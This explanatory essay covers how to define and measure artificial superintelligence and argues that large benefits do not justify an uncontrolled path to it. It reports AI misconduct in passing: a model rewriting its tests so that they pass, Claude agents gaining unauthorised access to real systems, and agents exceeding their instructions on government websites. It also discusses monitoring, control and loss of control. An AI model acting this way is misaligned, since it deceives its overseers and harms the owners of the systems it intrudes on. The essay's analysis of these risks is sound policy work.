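# Artificial superintelligence: what it is, and whether its benefits justify an uncontrolled path to it

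## What artificial superintelligence means and how it could be measured

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially more capable than humans across a broad range of important tasks. Many leading AI companies openly aim to build it. Supporters expect it to end diseases, extend lives and multiply wealth. Critics see a serious chance that humans permanently lose control of it. Both could be right, so much of the dispute is about the path to ASI. On a controlled path, developers take each large step only after showing that adequate safeguards for it work. On an uncontrolled path, nobody can reliably correct or stop the systems, or nobody can set how fast they advance.

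Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary widely. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. A coding model that passes its tests by quietly rewriting them is a small, everyday failure of alignment. Loss of control is when humans can no longer correct, constrain or shut down AI systems.

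Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes it as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the added labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. Progress can still slow down again if each gain requires much more effort than the last one supplied. Davidson therefore separates two questions that people tend to merge: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

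The debate about control uses "superintelligence" in an older and much narrower sense than the US government's new one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name covers all AI, including spam filters. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. More than two months later, some agencies still wrote "AI", and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found people still unsure what the new term meant.

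### From Good's machine to the bills of 2025

The older sense goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

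However, Good's argument requires only one part of this definition, superiority at machine design. A system that was better than every engineer at AI research but poor at writing poetry could set off his intelligence explosion without being ultraintelligent in his sense.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the word "superintelligence" into general use. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This excluded Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten Garry Kasparov the year before, because it was good only at chess. It also excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because Bostrom did not count them as intellects and because the scientific community cannot hold a real-time conversation.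 The book *Superintelligence* (2014) loosened the definition to an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It also distinguished systems that think like humans but much faster, systems made of many smaller minds, and systems whose thinking is qualitatively better. A large team of AI agents could qualify as the second kind.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates AI systems on performance and breadth. Performance runs from "emerging" (about an unskilled human) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow or general. The paper classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and superhuman.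 It classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as general and emerging, and listed no general system at a higher level. Superintelligence was defined as a general system with superhuman performance. The placements are long out of date, but it is still useful to rate performance and breadth separately, because a system may be superhuman at one task and mediocre at another.

The best-known current description of superintelligence comes from the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call for a prohibition that had 71,390 signatures by late 2026. It describes the companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This description appears in the introductory paragraph, and the sentence that people sign does not define the term.

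Lawmakers must close that gap because a statute's definition decides which systems the law covers. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, whose definition of artificial superintelligence has three conditions. The AI can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It could also modify or enhance itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to meet these conditions.

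The condition about performance is roughly what most people call AGI. For the two senators, a system that meets it is a superintelligence only if it also meets the condition about escaping control, which concerns danger rather than ability. So a system vastly more capable than any human, but demonstrably unable to escape human control, would arguably not be a superintelligence under the bill. That may be sensible for a law about risk, but it means that the bill and the Statement use the same word for different things.

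Other laws avoid the word. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI", and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold by the computing power used in training. Such thresholds are clear, but they become outdated. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, gives an example from the 1990s, when American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Leaving the term undefined doesn't solve the problem, because courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. If a future American statute banned "superintelligence" without defining it, a court would have to decide whether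 the renaming order had changed the word's ordinary meaning.

| Definition | How far beyond | Which humans | How broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | far | anyone, however clever | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom (1998) | much smarter | the best human brains | practically every field |
| Bostrom (2014) | greatly | humans | virtually all domains of interest |
| Morris and colleagues (2023), top general level | any margin | every human | a wide range of non-physical tasks |
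| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | significantly | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | match or exceed | humans | most domains or tasks |
| Working definition | substantially | humans | a broad range of important tasks |

### What the definition leaves open

The working definition in the last row is looser than most of the others. It has four adjustable parts, and anyone who says that superintelligence is near or far off has chosen a setting for each, usually without saying so.

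Where contests exist, the margin implied by "substantially" better can be measured. In the Elo system used for chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, and a player rated 800 points above should score about 0.99. Few important tasks have a rating system. In drug design or diplomacy, people can often tell that one performance is better than another, but not by how much. Percentiles do not help either, because they stop at the best human, which is where superintelligence begins. The margin can also be in speed or cost rather than quality. A system that does good work a thousand times faster than a person may matter more than one that does slightly better work at human speed.

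The choice of which humans to compare AI with matters just as much. Software passed the median adult at most school subjects years ago. The best living expert is much harder to beat, and a whole organisation is harder still, because its members divide labour and check each other's work, and it can retain knowledge for decades. Bostrom's 1998 definition compares AI with individual brains, which looks like the wrong comparison for the question of control. The people who would have to notice a misbehaving system and shut it down work in companies, agencies and armies, and a system that outsmarts any single engineer might still lose to a competent institution. But developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the institution may face more than one opponent.

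Any measure of superintelligence also depends on how many tasks it covers and which ones. Most authors leave out physical work. Among the remaining tasks, those that would deliver the benefits, such as finding drugs, overlap only partly with those that create the danger, such as hacking, persuasion and AI research. AI research is especially important because of the loop that Good described. According to Giella, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. If he is right, superiority at AI research could matter more than superiority at many other tasks.

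The date of superintelligence also depends on how many tasks the definition requires. Suppose each task has a date on which AI first beats humans at it by the required margin. If the definition requires all tasks, superintelligence arrives on the latest of those dates, so a single task can delay it indefinitely. If it requires half of all important tasks, superintelligence arrives on the median date. If AI reaches the required margin on half of the remaining tasks every two years, it passes 50 per cent of tasks after two years, 90 per cent after about six and a half, and 99 per cent after a little over thirteen. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology could therefore date superintelligence eleven years apart if one requires 50 per cent of tasks and the other requires 99 per cent.

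In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. The forecasts are now out of date, but a 69-year gap between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions is a good reason to distrust any date given without a definition of the milestone.

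### The AI of December 2026 against three definitions

The case that today's systems qualify as superintelligent starts with mathematics. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports that one of its models has started producing groundbreaking results in the field, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The results on research judgment look very different.

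METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models do better on tasks with automatically checkable answers than on tasks that require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR rates tasks by how long they take people. On checkable tasks, the length that leading models can handle has kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On tasks that require judgment, models graded philosophical arguments worse than humans did. Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, although METR rated the newest designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

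The way developers train models may explain much of this. They improve a model at mathematics and coding by rewarding correct solutions, which a computer can check. This method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. OpenAI has reported a related gap, with its models doing worse on real-world tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, though people disagree about how to interpret this, according to Newsroom America. METR's original tasks were both easier and simpler to check, so the gap alone does not show which difference matters.

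The systems of December 2026 are far from superintelligent by the Statement's definition. "Essentially all cognitive tasks" includes designing a useful test and weighing a philosophical argument, and METR found nothing close to a significant lead over all humans on either.

The working definition is harder to apply. In mathematics, the results that OpenAI reports suggest a real margin over humans, though they do not measure it. AI's range is not yet broad, and it is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Someone who thinks most important work is of that kind could reasonably say the threshold is near, but someone who thinks such work is mostly deciding what is worth doing will say it is some way off.

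The Hawley-Blumenthal definition comes closest to being met, because it asks only that AI match or exceed humans in most domains and have the potential for self-improvement. Evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff studied Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, from the inside. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own contribution was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

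Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Capability grows with computing power and with better algorithms. If the two normally contribute about equally and computing power keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. But improving algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. In a simple model where both matter equally, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

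The estimate rests on a very simple model, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. It can still be consistent with METR's finding that models are weak at designing evaluations, because METR asked models to come up with the designs themselves, while researchers who work alongside a model can choose the problems and discard the bad ideas. A model can therefore speed researchers up tenfold and still be a weak researcher on its own. If so, people now do much less of the work of building AI, and what they still contribute is largely judgment.

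### Universal intelligence

All these tests depend on somebody's list of tasks. The most ambitious attempt to do without a list is the formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their starting point was that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

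where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that pays out a bounded total reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. One that needs a 10-bit program counts for about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits for about a millionth. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, above all in simple ones.

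The formula settles the question of breadth by covering every computable environment, and it sets no ceiling at human level. But nobody can calculate it, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given thing, which makes K uncomputable. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built an approximation that tests agents on randomly sampled short programs. It works for small learning algorithms but is far from a test of research ability.

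A deeper problem is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of language can overturn the ranking of agents, and they called the measure entirely subjective. The measure also weights environments by simplicity rather than by their importance to people, so a complex task such as curing Alzheimer's disease would count for little. The formula defines general ability precisely, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether a given system has crossed a threshold.

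### Perplexity

Perplexity, by contrast, is easy to compute, and laboratories already use it. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. To measure how well it has learned, developers run it on new text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 1/4, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are about 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, and their average, also about 1.39, is the loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

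Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that how well a model predicts text can measure its intelligence. A good predictor of data is also a good compressor of it, and Pachocki thinks that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. With the essay, OpenAI released its models' log-perplexity (lower is better) on a fixed sample of its own code, which laboratories normally keep secret. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

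In terms of probability, those seemingly tiny differences mean that GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical (geometric average) chance of 37 per cent, GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent, and the model that did the mathematics gave it 47 per cent. The next window is at around 50 per cent.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

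That second line rests on a few months of data from one company, which is too little to establish a general law. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the bend, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and then released two years of accumulated research roughly at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may come from the measurement itself, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Broader capability indices show no such bend. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan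 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The main objection to perplexity is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's general capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In Kaplan's data, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90) but also a lower capability score (137), so ranking the two models by loss puts them in the wrong order.

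OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the share of progress that perplexity misses in models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (the plausible range is 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov acknowledges that it is uncertain whether this also holds for the closed laboratories. If it does, perplexity captures about half of the improvement in capability.

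Perplexity can also be manipulated, which is a problem because OpenAI wants laboratories to base shared limits on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones exist. Even honest comparisons between companies are difficult because each splits text into tokens differently, as Pachocki concedes. Text is never fully predictable, so loss must stop falling somewhere above zero, and Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows where.

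The most serious problem with using perplexity to define superintelligence is that its scale has no useful human reference point. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict the next token. The people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3 that could barely hold a conversation. By this measure, AI passed humans before ChatGPT existed. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss either, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its chart. A developer who predicts a loss of 0.69 can expect a stronger model without knowing what it will be able to do.

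## Why large benefits do not by themselves justify an uncontrolled path

People who want to control the development of superintelligence rarely deny that the benefits could be enormous. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's founders predicted "astonishing" economic growth and also suggested a cap on how much AI capability may grow each year. These positions are consistent because the more superintelligence could bring, the more people stand to lose by getting it wrong.

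### Two meanings of "uncontrolled"

A path to superintelligence can be uncontrolled because nobody can stop the systems or because nobody sets the pace of development. Even if every company could switch off its own models, none could slow the field, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Laboratory staff said in a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, July 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives increasingly agree that they cannot safely slow the race on their own. President Trump has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

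Either problem can occur without the other. A government project that advances slowly and carefully could still build something it cannot shut down, and companies racing each other could happen to build systems that obey every instruction. But racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for testing, and recursive self-improvement could shorten that time further.

Perfect obedience would not solve every problem either. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, points out that governments have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Ball warns that a state whose army and revenue come from machines may no longer need that cooperation, so people could lose their power while still voting in elections. AI that faithfully served a small group would be under control in both senses but might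 still leave most people worse off.

### The argument

The case against an uncontrolled path has four premises:

1. The benefits of superintelligence arrive only if the outcome is good.
2. The path that developers take changes the chance of a good outcome.
3. A controlled path can still reach most of the benefits, only later.
4. Loss of control may be irreversible, in which case there is no second attempt.

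Large benefits are therefore not enough to justify an uncontrolled path. Anyone who defends that path also has to show that the losses from waiting would outweigh the value of the added safety.

This conclusion leaves open that the harm from waiting might be too great. It rules out comparing uncontrolled superintelligence with no superintelligence at all, as if those were the only options. The great benefit of a life-saving operation is no reason to skip sterilising the instruments, unless the patient would die in the meantime.

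### Comparing the two paths

Let B be the value of the benefits if all goes well. Let u be the catastrophe probability on the uncontrolled path, meaning the chance that building superintelligence kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and let c be the same probability on the controlled path. D is the share of the benefits that survives the delay. If the only cost of a catastrophe is the loss of the benefits, the uncontrolled path is worth (1 − u) × B on average, and the controlled path is worth (1 − c) × D × B. B appears on both sides and cancels out, so the controlled path is better when

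D > (1 − u) / (1 − c)

If u is 20 per cent and c is 5 per cent, the controlled path is better when D exceeds 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84 per cent. In other words, the delay must destroy less than about 16 per cent of the value. This threshold is the same whether superintelligence would cure one disease or all of them.

The largest share of the benefits that a delay may destroy is (u − c) / (1 − c). For other values of u and c it comes to:

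| Risk without control (u) | Risk with control (c) | Largest acceptable loss from delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 47% |
| 20% | 1% | 19% |
| 20% | 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 15% | 6% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 1% |

Under this formula, the case for a delay depends mostly on the amount of risk that control removes, and much less on the initial risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous but expects safety work to achieve little would therefore have almost no reason to accept a delay.

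The risk c includes everything that can go wrong on the controlled path, such as safeguards failing or a less careful developer building superintelligence first. D includes every loss from waiting, but working out how many years of delay a given D allows takes a separate calculation. If "control" meant a permanent ban in practice, D would be zero, and the uncontrolled path would be the better choice under the formula at any risk short of certain catastrophe.

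### When catastrophe also destroys what people already have

That last result is absurd, and it comes from treating a catastrophe as nothing worse than missing out. Human extinction would also destroy everything that people have now. Let k be the value of what they have, as a multiple of the new benefits. The uncontrolled path is then worth (1 − u) × (k + 1) and the controlled path (1 − c) × (k + D), both in units of B. The largest acceptable loss from delay grows to

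(1 + k) × (u − c) / (1 − c)

If the risks are still 20 per cent on the uncontrolled path and 5 per cent on the controlled one, and existing goods are worth as much as the new benefits (k = 1), the controlled path is better as long as delay destroys less than about 32 per cent of the new benefits. The limit was 16 per cent when existing goods were not counted. If existing goods are worth more than about 5.3 times the new benefits, the controlled path is better even if delay destroys all of the new benefits.

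So the size of the benefits does matter once a catastrophe can destroy existing goods, because larger benefits make k smaller and justify less patience. But however large the benefits become, the acceptable loss never falls below the original 16 per cent, because a catastrophe would forfeit those benefits too. Even enormous benefits therefore cannot justify haste unless delay would destroy a large enough part of them.

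### Do the premises hold?

The premise that the benefits arrive only if the outcome is good is slightly too strong, because some might arrive after superintelligence is built but before a catastrophe. If a tenth of the benefits came even when things went wrong, the acceptable loss in the simple example would fall only from 16 to 14 per cent.

The case is harder to judge if humanity loses control but lives comfortably, with good medicine and no say over its future. Ball writes that no amount of growth or discovery would be worth that loss of autonomy. Others might accept the loss in exchange for the benefits, and they would consider some of the outcomes counted here as catastrophes to be good. Forecasts cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what people value.

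In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the path changes the risk. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable but wants development to slow down enough to be safe. Amodei is not a neutral source, because Anthropic's whole strategy relies on care reducing risk, but the claim is plausible for most technologies.

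It is least plausible at the extremes. If alignment turns out to be easy, careless developers will manage it too, and u and c will both be close to zero. If alignment is close to impossible with present methods, ordinary care will not help much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the second position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, concludes that the only acceptable course is a halt, possibly for decades, under an agreement led by the United States and China. On this view, Amodei's careful development would still be close to an uncontrolled path.

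The proposed halt is meant to be temporary, which fits the premise that most of the benefits can come later. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and does not expect to prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher and colleagues would lift their halt once development can proceed safely, and would let people keep using existing AI until then. They admit that their proposed agreement would mean giving up beneficial capabilities and would create some risk of authoritarian rule.

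But a pause intended to be temporary might not end as planned. OpenAI's founders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Governments that built such a regime might be slow to dismantle it, and officials could keep finding reasons to wait. This premise seems to have the least evidence of the four, because nobody has yet halted a technology of this kind worldwide and then restarted it on schedule.

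Loss of control differs from most other dangers of AI because it may be irreversible. Humanity could probably survive AI-enabled wars, terrorism or mass unemployment, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but it might never recover from systems able to disempower it permanently. Delay is easier to undo, because developers can speed up again if safety turns out to be easier than expected.

This makes it valuable to learn before acting. Suppose that superintelligence carries either a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe or no risk at all, with equal odds, and nobody knows which. Building it at once preserves 80 per cent of the benefits on average. A safety fix would cut the 40 per cent risk to 5 per cent, but the delay would lose a fifth of the benefits. Developers who always apply the fix preserve only 78 per cent, which is slightly worse than building at once. But if a test that uses up 5 per cent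 of the benefits can reveal the true risk, developers can apply the fix only when they need it, and the average rises to about 83 per cent. An uncontrolled path forgoes this gain because nobody is in a position to act on the test result.

### How well developers control today's AI

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in detail that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, the company expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophic harm. It also says it could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than it believes, or if dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

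Evaluators at METR reviewed that case in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The evaluators were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

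In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models doing AI research was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

These findings are reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but they give reason to worry about superintelligence. If the risk is low because models are not capable enough to do great harm, that protection weakens as they become more capable and would be absent with a superintelligent system.

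There were also real failures of control in 2026, when AI agents acted outside their assigned tasks in several incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, which the company had deliberately run without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Ball describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which agents built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated.

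OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to deploy next, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The company kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. It also expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some of its training.

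In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again, Condon reports.

The pauses are good evidence that developers can still stop their systems, and a two-week delay is tiny compared with the losses in the table above. Holding back a training run until there is evidence that it is safe is also what a controlled path requires. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as enough evidence, and its pauses came after the incidents. Nothing obliged its rivals to stop at the same time.

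### What experts estimate

The most widely cited estimate of the danger comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers that also produced the forecasts for automating every task and every occupation. The survey asked how likely AI progress was to lead to human extinction or to a comparably lasting and "severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this question. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, but a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

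The answers to that question do not give either of the numbers needed for the formula. The question was about AI advances in general, so each answer combines u and c, weighted by how likely the researcher thinks each path is. A researcher who puts the risk at 20 per cent without control and 2 per cent with it, and the chance of uncontrolled development at one in six, would answer 5 per cent. A researcher may therefore give a low answer because they expect people to be careful, and such an answer is a poor argument for an uncontrolled path.

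The same paper reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted question, which asked about "unimpeded" AI advances and so came closer to asking about u. The median answer before the event fell between 40 and 60 per cent. But people who attend an event on extinction risk are unusually likely to worry about it, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, so nobody can tell how much the wording affected the answers.

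A newer survey does separate two scenarios, but by the speed of AI progress rather than by control. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2 per cent if it is slow.

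Those figures may be poor values for u and c, because much of the difference between them may reflect how capable the technology is rather than how carefully people develop it. In the rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, while in the slow one it remains a capable assistant. Using the figures anyway would give an acceptable loss of about 8 per cent. The survey also left out permanent disempowerment without mass death. Its most useful evidence for the argument may be the written reasoning, in which optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale could happen.

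People who work on national security seem uneasy too. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, over half of respondents thought the risk of a catastrophe from loss of control was already at or above the level they consider acceptable. The survey closed before the recent incidents, as the institute notes in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

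Some insiders go further. An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Individuals who speak out are not a representative sample of insiders.

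The wider profession seems less alarmed when surveys ask about worries instead of probabilities. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential danger was not their main worry (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with the 2023 results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

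### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades and under human control. They think that all estimates of the probability of extinction through AI lack a sound basis. To estimate the chance of an event, forecasters need either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of what causes it. For extinction through AI they have neither, so their percentages are guesses. No one can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting something that can happen only once.

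Narayanan and Kapoor also expect control to be easier than critics fear. Alignment is only one way to control a system. Engineers can also restrict what it may access, monitor and audit its behaviour, and build in fail-safes that work even if it is misaligned. A company is unlikely to trust AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions should fail early, while the stakes are low. Adoption also takes time. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

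OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a normal technology, so society will have time to adapt and conventional policy should work. In the second, superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, and typical regulation may not be able to do much. In either case, OpenAI considered it obvious that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

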